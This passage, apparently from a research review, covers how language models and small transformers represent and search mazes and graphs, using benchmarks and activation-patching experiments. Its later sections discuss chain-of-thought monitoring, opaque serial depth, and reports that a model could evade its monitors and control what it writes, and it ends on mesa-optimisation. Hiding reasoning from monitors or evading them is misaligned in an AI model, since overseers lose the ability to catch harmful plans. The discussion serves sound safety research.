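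### The same maze as a list and as a drawing

A model that had formed a map of a maze should be able to use it whether the prompt listed the open connections or drew the walls in characters. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tested this with mazes from the maze-dataset library. There were 50 mazes of each size, with loops, and the start and goal were in opposite corners. The models received no solved examples. In the table, "reasoning" means that the prompt told the model to think step by step before giving the path:

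| Model | List, 5×5, no reasoning | List, 5×5, reasoning | List, 9×9, reasoning | Drawing, 5×5, reasoning | Drawing, 9×9, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 42% | 34% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 24% | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 24% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 8% | 32% | 12% |

Three of the four models did far better with the list. GPT-5-mini did equally badly with both, and step-by-step instructions did not help it. Without those instructions, the models typically headed straight for the goal and ignored the walls.

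The scores are probably somewhat too low, because only the reference path counted as correct, even if another path was just as short. The contrast between prompts is also hard to interpret. Under a third prompt, the models had to give the path before explaining it, so the explanation should not have helped. Yet Gemini solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes this way, almost as many as when it reasoned first. Perhaps the models reasoned before giving the path anyway, or something else in the wording helped.

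The models also answered four questions about distances in one maze, the last of which repeated the first. Gemini repeated its breadth-first search in nearly the same words, and GPT-5-mini also worked out the answer again. Claude often referred to its earlier analysis, and DeepSeek just gave the answer. The study concludes that models tend to treat each question separately instead of building up spatial knowledge. That fits Gemini and GPT-5-mini better than the other two. Even for them, repeating a calculation does not show that they lack an internal map, because the study examined only the models' answers and not their internal vectors.

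### Where a long route goes wrong

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) tried to find out which part of navigation fails. They generated 1,050 mazes without loops, from 3×3 to 30×30 cells, and tested three older chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. On small mazes, a list of the open cells' coordinates worked best of four formats, and a picture worked far worse.

The models' success at writing out the whole path fell nearly to zero by the time the mazes reached 10×10, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On much larger mazes, the same models still answered 30% to 75% of separate questions correctly, such as which neighbouring cells were open or which branch led to the goal. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have the individual skills but cannot combine them over a long route. Scores near 75% support this conclusion better than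 scores near 30%, because guessing would be right 25% of the time on most of the questions and 50% on one.

Small error rates also add up over a long route. If a model chose correctly at 90% of junctions, it would get through ten junctions without a mistake only about 35% of the time. The first mistake was a wrong branch at a junction in 59% of failed attempts, a misread wall or position in 39%, and a wrong general direction in 1%. Mistakes by the small maze-solving models also tended to begin where the model had to choose a direction.

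In another experiment, a program walked along the corridors and consulted the model only at junctions, telling it that it was at one. The program also led the model back out of dead ends. This raised GPT-4o's success rate by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but the model failed again once mazes reached 30×30. Much of the improvement may be due to the program's backtracking, since even a model that often chose the wrong branch could reach the goal with enough attempts.

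Older reasoning models had trouble with whole mazes too. *GraphWalk* (2026) gave seven OpenAI models, including o3-mini and o4-mini, complete 10×10 mazes with walls in half the cells and paths of at least 15 steps. Without tools, the models failed to find valid paths.

### Pictures turned into text

Newer models do much better when they can reason at length. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of 100 mazes from 5×5 to 13×13 cells, some of them with no way through. For each maze, the model had to decide whether the goal was reachable and give the length and moves of a shortest path. It could not use tools. In some tests it received a correct drawing of the maze in text characters instead of a picture. The table shows the number of mazes solved at different reasoning settings:

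| Model and input | No reasoning | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, picture | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4, picture | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, picture | 6 | 2 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text grid | Not tested | 80 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7, picture | Not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text grid | Not tested | 90 | Not tested |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all 8 of the mazes with few or no walls, but only 7 of the other 92. It could therefore read simple pictures, and most of its failures must have come later, in finding the path. The answer format made this harder because a model that filled it in from top to bottom had to give the path's length before writing any moves.

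At low and medium reasoning effort, the model could write out its search before answering, so those scores do not measure latent search. GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,096 tokens per solved maze at low effort and about twice as many at medium effort. Even the scores without reasoning are only a rough measure of latent search, because the model could still use each move it wrote to choose the next.

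The Claude models' visible reasoning shows how they approached the task. They first turned the picture into a text grid, row by row, then tried out paths one after another until they met a wall. Both steps could go wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 read one 8×8 maze as 10×10 and then searched a maze that did not exist. A correct text grid removed this source of error, which explains most of the improvement for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It also shows that a text drawing is not too hard for every model, despite the low scores on such drawings in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*

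Another prompt told the models to trace the route visually and not to build a grid or run a search in text. Sonnet 4.6 began mapping out the rows anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the standard one.

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that all the models translate the picture and then search by brute force. The evidence is strongest for the Claude models, whose reasoning was visible. For the GPT models, the main evidence is that their scores rise steeply with reasoning. But a written search can misrepresent how a model found its answer, as the small models trained on swapped traces showed.

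GPT-5.5 solved four of ten harder mazes of 20×20 cells, and three of those four had no way through. Only two of the six failures reached the token limit, although Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to searches that outgrew it. In another, the model wrongly reported that there was no path. In the remaining three, it gave the right length but a path that the scoring program rejected. The program stored at most 50 shortest paths per maze, so one of the rejected paths might have been correct.

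### The newest models

The most recent results, from November 2026, are in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), which puts models in picture mazes of 8×8 to 14×14 cells with keys, doors, switches and gates. The models move one action at a time and have to work out what the objects do, so the task tests more than path-finding. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each tried the same 50 mazes and together succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B together succeeded in 6 of 150.

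These totals are low mostly because of the switches. No model solved any of the 35 mazes that contained a switch and a gate. On the other 15 mazes, the two newest models succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, and the three older ones in 6 of 45. In 38 of their 105 attempts at the switch mazes, the older models reached a working switch but did not use it, although a single action would have opened the gate.

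Text again made the task much easier. In preliminary tests on 15 other mazes, the three older models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when they received both a picture and a description of the current state, but in only 5 with the picture alone. The total fell from 27 to 11 when the models had to write the entire sequence of actions in advance instead of choosing one action at a time.

Small, cheap models are still weak at this kind of task. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), none of four such models did better than a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells or larger. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on ordinary text mazes, so it is unclear how large a maze they could solve.

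### Three people in a family tree

Maze scores cannot show how a model represents the graph in its prompt. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in 11 open-weight models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relations between three entities, for example:

Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

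The model then had to answer a question such as "Is Carol's grandmother Alice?" The researchers used 14 types of relation, including comparisons of age and height, company hierarchies and gene networks. They read the answer from the next-token probabilities and switched off thinking mode in models that had it, so the models had to combine the two relations without writing any steps. Most models with more than about ten billion parameters could do this, even when made-up three-letter names replaced the familiar ones.

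To find out what the model had stored, the researchers ran "mosaic experiments". They recorded the model's internal vectors at every layer for each token in the two statements, did the same for a second prompt, and combined parts of the two recordings. They then asked a question while holding the combined vectors fixed, so the model had to answer from them. This is a form of activation patching that replaces a token's vectors at all layers at once.

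In the main experiment, the second prompt described another family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve":

```
first family     Alice → Beth → Carol
second family    Daisy → Eve  → Fiona

mosaic           Alice has daughter [Eve].  Beth has daughter Carol.
```

The model output Alice as Eve's mother. This is the expected answer if the vectors at "Eve" contained only her name and a marker for the middle role in the family, because Eve would then take Beth's place. If the vectors had contained the fact that Eve's mother is Daisy, the model should have output Daisy.

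The model also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second statement still contained the vectors for "Beth". The marker must therefore stand for Eve's role in the whole family, as daughter of the first person and mother of the third, not just for the daughter in the first statement. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model split the probability between Beth and Eve, since both names now had the same role.

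The causal mask prevents the first "Beth" from using the second statement, so the model probably gives Beth a marker when her name first appears and copies it to the second "Beth" when the name appears again. The shared marker would then connect the two statements.

The marker might just record where the name stood in the text. To test this, Qin and colleagues swapped the position information of the first two names in two ways, and the answers hardly changed.

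### Adding a role to a name

The researchers then tested whether the name and the role are stored as a simple sum. If n is the name and s is the role, the vector would be approximately

a(n, s) ≈ φ(n) + ψ(s)

where φ gives the part that depends on the name and ψ the part that depends on the role. The difference between one person's vectors in two roles should then be the same for everyone, because the name cancels out:

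a(Daisy, third) − a(Daisy, first) ≈ ψ(third) − ψ(first)

The researchers measured this difference in two prompts that put Daisy in first and third place. Then, in a prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, they added the difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. The model answered as if the two had swapped places, with Carol as the grandmother and Alice as the granddaughter. The swap worked for most of the models and relations.

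An additive code lets a model apply what it has learned about family trees to names it has never seen in one, because it only has to add the new name to a role it has already learned. Random vertex labels in the synthetic tasks require a similar separation of a vertex's label from its role.

### Links that the model joins only when needed

A model could store the two relations as separate links and follow them when a question requires it. Or it could give each person a position in a space as it reads, so that Carol's position already reflects both relations. Her relationship to Alice would then be available immediately, much as learned distances let a model choose a step without tracing a path.

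To tell these apart, the researchers used two prompts that differed only in the first relation:

| Prompt | First relation | Second relation | Carol is Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Granddaughter |
| Source of the new vectors | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Sister |

They took the vectors from the second prompt, starting at the second "has daughter" and ending at "Carol", and put them in the first. The models should then answer that Carol is Alice's sister if Carol's vectors contained her position relative to Alice, but still answer that she is Alice's granddaughter if they contained only her link to Beth. The models generally answered "granddaughter", which suggests that they store links between pairs of people and combine them when processing the question.

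There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. With the two prompts reversed, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions as expected from pairwise links and others as expected from positions, even when the altered vectors were the same. A model may therefore work out some relationships in advance while also storing the separate links. Brinkmann's small tree model also joined some links in advance, at register tokens that came before the goal. It is unclear why a language model uses one kind of information for some questions and the other kind for others.

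### Planting a false memory

Each key that an attention head can match has a value, which is the content the head copies. The researchers found two groups of key-value pairs, one in which the key identifies a name and the value gives its role, and another in which the key identifies a role and the value gives the name.

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model would use Beth's name to find her role, follow the link to her mother's role and then look up the name for that role. The researchers checked this order by replacing keys or values in parts of the model with averages over many prompts with different names, which removed the information about names there. The model still answered correctly when names remained only in the earlier layers' keys and the later layers' values. It failed with the opposite arrangement.

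In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, or about 1% of those stored for the two statements, were enough to keep most of the model's performance on the family-tree questions. At some stages, the model could also answer from the remaining keys and values alone.

The researchers then edited only the values that connect the first role to the name Alice, replacing them with Daisy's. The model still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it now answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother. These answers contradict each other because the questions depend on different lookups. The first question uses Alice's name to find her role, and the edit did not affect that lookup. The second has to turn that role back into a name, and the edited values supplied Daisy instead of Alice.

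### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments provide stronger evidence of a usable map than the maze scores do, because changing the stored information changed the answers as predicted. The map is closer to a list of links with interchangeable labels than to a drawing with distances. The small maze-solving models also had features for single connections.

But a graph with three vertices and two edges has no wrong branch to explore, and each question can be answered by following at most two links. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a model would merge paths, trace back from a goal or fail altogether on a larger graph. In star-graph tests, even GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 could look only a few steps ahead without writing anything down.

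The result suggests why written reasoning helps so much with mazes. If a model stores links separately and joins them only when asked a question, a long route requires many joins, and written steps spread these over many forward passes. Qin and colleagues add that the written steps create new internal vectors, which later tokens can use just as they use those from the prompt. The model could then change its map while it searches, but their experiments cover only the vectors from the original statements.

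## What small models can and cannot show about large ones

Researchers study path-finding in small transformers partly because they hope to learn something about large language models. Saparov and colleagues argue that choosing the next vertex on a path is equivalent to proof search in a simple logic that almost every richer logic contains, so a model that cannot do it cannot do more complex reasoning either. Because a program can generate unlimited training data for the task, they also treat their results as an estimate of how well transformers could learn to search at best.

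Brinkmann and colleagues expect the mechanisms they found to help explain larger models, but say it is unclear whether models trained on natural language solve path-finding tasks the same way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses tasks that resemble pretraining data because models often do better on them. A failure on a shuffled list of edges may therefore understate what a language model can do with ordinary text.

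### Limits on depth

The theorems about depth apply most directly to large models because they cover transformers of a given design at any size. If TC0 and L differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, including a large language model, can decide connectivity on graphs of every size in one forward pass.

But these theorems concern the hardest graphs as their size grows without limit. The smaller Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers, in which ideal path merging would cover 2³¹ edges, or about two billion. That is far more than would fit in a prompt, so the theorems cannot explain why a language model fails at a lookahead of 8.

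Ma and Sojoudi suggest that their construction helps explain why search horizons in experiments depend on depth. The numbers are far apart, however. With eight layers, their formula gives a horizon of 1 + 2⁵ = 33 edges, while the eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained learned a lookahead of 3, and quadrupling its layers did not help. (The comparison is rough, because the construction has no causal mask and may need longer vectors.)

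*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a limit on all unwritten reasoning, including graph search. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and marks the points that a person can read, such as output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

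The calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models are 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. These bounds cannot be converted into a number of search steps, because one lookup takes many operations and finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable.

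There is some evidence that the one-way flow of information from lower to higher layers limits real language models. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, let lower layers read higher-layer vectors from other positions. With this change, a one-layer transformer matched a two-layer one, and four pretrained models improved on five reasoning datasets. But the researchers traced many failures on chained questions, such as naming the spouse of Mozart's mother, to conflicting signals when the model extracts the answer, which is a different problem from running out of layers.

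These limits apply differently to a model that writes out its steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The depth theorems hold for large models, but they allow much deeper search than any model tested so far has managed in one forward pass.

### Algorithms

Brinkmann's tree model and Saparov's graph model show that training can produce backward chaining and path merging. Large language models have a similar architecture and also learn by gradient descent, so they could learn the same algorithms, but they could also learn different ones.

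Some components recur across models. The attention head that joins the two ends of an edge in Brinkmann's model resembles the "previous token heads" observed in pretrained models. The backward search also seems not to depend on the model's unusual vocabulary, which had separate tokens for each edge's source and target. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) drops that distinction and describes the same search at the last token of the prompt. It also notes that the exact circuit for joining path segments remains unexplained.

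Saparov and colleagues suggest that transformers may use path merging for reasoning in general. The vector for each fact would then contain the set of facts that follow from it. The evidence from pretrained models is mostly against this. In the family trees that Qin and colleagues tested, the models stored links between pairs of people and usually joined them only when a question required it. A model that merged sets while reading would already have joined the links.

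The two findings may differ because the tasks differed. Saparov's model always answered the same kind of question and received the goal together with the graph, so merging in advance helped every time. Qin's models had to process the statements before the question arrived, and with only two links, merging in advance offered little benefit.

If a pretrained model used backward chaining, the intermediate results should appear in order across its layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looked for that order in GPT-J and Llama 3, using questions that chain several facts. On three-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 5 on average in both models, but the intermediate answers became readable there only around layers 10 and 11 in GPT-J and 15 to 18 in Llama 3. A model that did one lookup per layer would not produce this pattern. But the models may have learned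 some answers by direct association, and they may not use everything that researchers can read from their vectors.

Ordinary sentences provide better causal evidence that pretrained models work back from a goal. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word in Qwen-3 models. Switching these features off made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously got it right, and strengthening them corrected many failures. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

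In rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time, but they did not adapt the rest of the line to the rhyming word, so they seem to plan backward only over short distances. Mechanisms may not even carry over from one pretrained model to another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) concludes that the places where plans influence the output develop only at particular scales and in particular architectures.

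*GraphGhost* (2025) takes a tracing method from a small path-finding transformer and applies it to reasoning tasks in real language models, but tracing which tokens influenced an answer does not by itself show whether a model's reach doubles with each layer. The most suggestive evidence of multi-step backtracking in large models is still that their wrong answers on star graphs were often on the correct chain but too close to the goal. The small models provide algorithms to look for in large ones, but none of these studies has demonstrated path merging or a long backward chain inside a pretrained language model.

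### Failures that more scale might not fix

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* predicts that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. Applying this to large language models assumes that the flat trend across models of up to 60 million parameters continues in larger models, and that the training data were close to ideal. Huang and colleagues later got much further with gradual training, so the data were not ideal and the earlier results are not an upper bound on what transformers can learn.

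The star-graph results seem to support the prediction at a much larger scale. The longest lookahead that training could discover rose only from 3 steps in a transformer with 1.6 million parameters to 5 in GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 reached 7 with examples in its prompt. But counting steps may understate the improvement. If training is a blind search with ten candidate operations for each step, two more steps mean a hundred times as many combinations.

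Size helped more when training moved from easy to hard problems, as it did for the Pythia models. Newer models have also improved faster than expected at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra already roughly matches the 30-minute time horizon previously predicted for the end of the decade. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the paper's 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Training may have contributed as much as size to this improvement.

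Most of the failure also disappears when models write out their steps, as they did on star graphs and picture mazes of moderate size. The claim that scale will not help therefore holds only in the narrow sense that making a model larger does little to help it discover a long search if training rewards only the final answer and includes no easier cases. Whether large models can search under other conditions remains largely open.

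### Whether models must write their plans down

Xu and colleagues see the same results as support for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful behaviour. If a model cannot discover long plans internally, it has to write them down unless someone teaches it to plan without writing. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that when a task requires written reasoning, the text tends to reflect how the model reached its answer. A monitor could then catch a harmful plan by reading it.

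The paper mostly qualifies this argument. It notes that star graphs contain no local clues, whereas tasks such as proving theorems or writing code may have clues that let a model avoid a long search, and that its results do not rule out deeper latent planning. However, an appendix says that the work "confirms that externalizing reasoning is indeed a fundamental necessity". Results from one family of graphs and one way of training cannot establish that.

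Models may well use shortcuts instead of searching. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models to store a star graph in their weights, the models could find the first step by comparing vectors, without tracing the chain. A model might also need little search to form a harmful plan from familiar knowledge.

Models can also learn latent search gradually, as Xu and colleagues showed by removing written steps one at a time during training. They object that developers do not typically use special methods for teaching latent reasoning when training the strongest models. But ordinary training data also contain problems of varying difficulty, and the star-graph experiments deliberately excluded that variation.

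The argument also depends on the architecture. In a standard transformer, only written tokens carry results from the last layer back to the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth grows in other designs, for L layers, T tokens and vectors of length D:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L · (log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent blocks | (L + T) · log D |
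| Continuous thoughts that people cannot read | Roughly one more forward pass for every thought |
| Persistent memory that people cannot read | No limit |

With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 100,000 tokens, the formulas give about 900 for the standard transformer and 1.2 million for the recurrent network, leaving out constant factors.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to report a version of opaque serial depth, which developers can determine before training a model. It has grown slowly in open-weight models and would probably keep growing slowly as standard transformers get larger, but designs that reason in internal vectors could raise it sharply. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that one new design, a model that refines its text over several diffusion steps, keeps most of the transparency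 of chain of thought, but warns that future models may not.

OpenAI has already changed its architecture somewhat. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of GPT-6 Astra runs in a loop, which saves computing power but keeps some of the reasoning out of the text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

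According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI nevertheless acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra could evade its monitors when tests instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit Xu and colleagues' argument, since harder tasks would still force the model to write more down.

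But Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as saying that the ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and notes that Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes. A limit on depth does not address this, because it may force a model to write many tokens but does not make them understandable. Small models that solve mazes have found correct paths after writing out irrelevant searches, and large models can store intermediate results at rows of dots.

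The star-graph results therefore support only part of the case for monitoring. They suggest that models need written tokens for long searches they have not learned to do internally, but they do not show that a monitor could read the plan in those tokens.

### A goal in the prompt or a goal in the weights

Some researchers trained models to solve mazes because they worried about mesa-optimisation, in which a network may search in pursuit of an objective of its own. The tree and graph models show that a transformer can learn real search, at least on small graphs, which critics of this worry could once doubt. However, these models provide no evidence about learned objectives.

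In all of these path-finding tasks, the researchers specify the goal. If they put a different goal in the prompt, the same attention heads in Brinkmann's model trace a different path. The model uses search as a subroutine to find a path to whatever goal it is given.

The planned words in Hanna and Ameisen's study are an intermediate case. The word "accountant" is not in the prompt, so the model generates this small goal itself and outputs "an" rather than "a" to fit it. But the goal comes from the sentence and lasts only a few words. A mesa-optimisation objective would come from training and influence the model's outputs across many prompts, even when it conflicted with the instructions.

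Researchers could look for such an objective by training a model on mazes where the named goal is always in the top right corner, then moving the goal. A model that still went to the corner might be searching for a path there, or it might only have learned to move up and to the right, which requires no search. To distinguish these, researchers could block the usual route to the corner and check whether the model finds a detour, then use activation patching to test whether its search starts from the corner or from the goal in the prompt.
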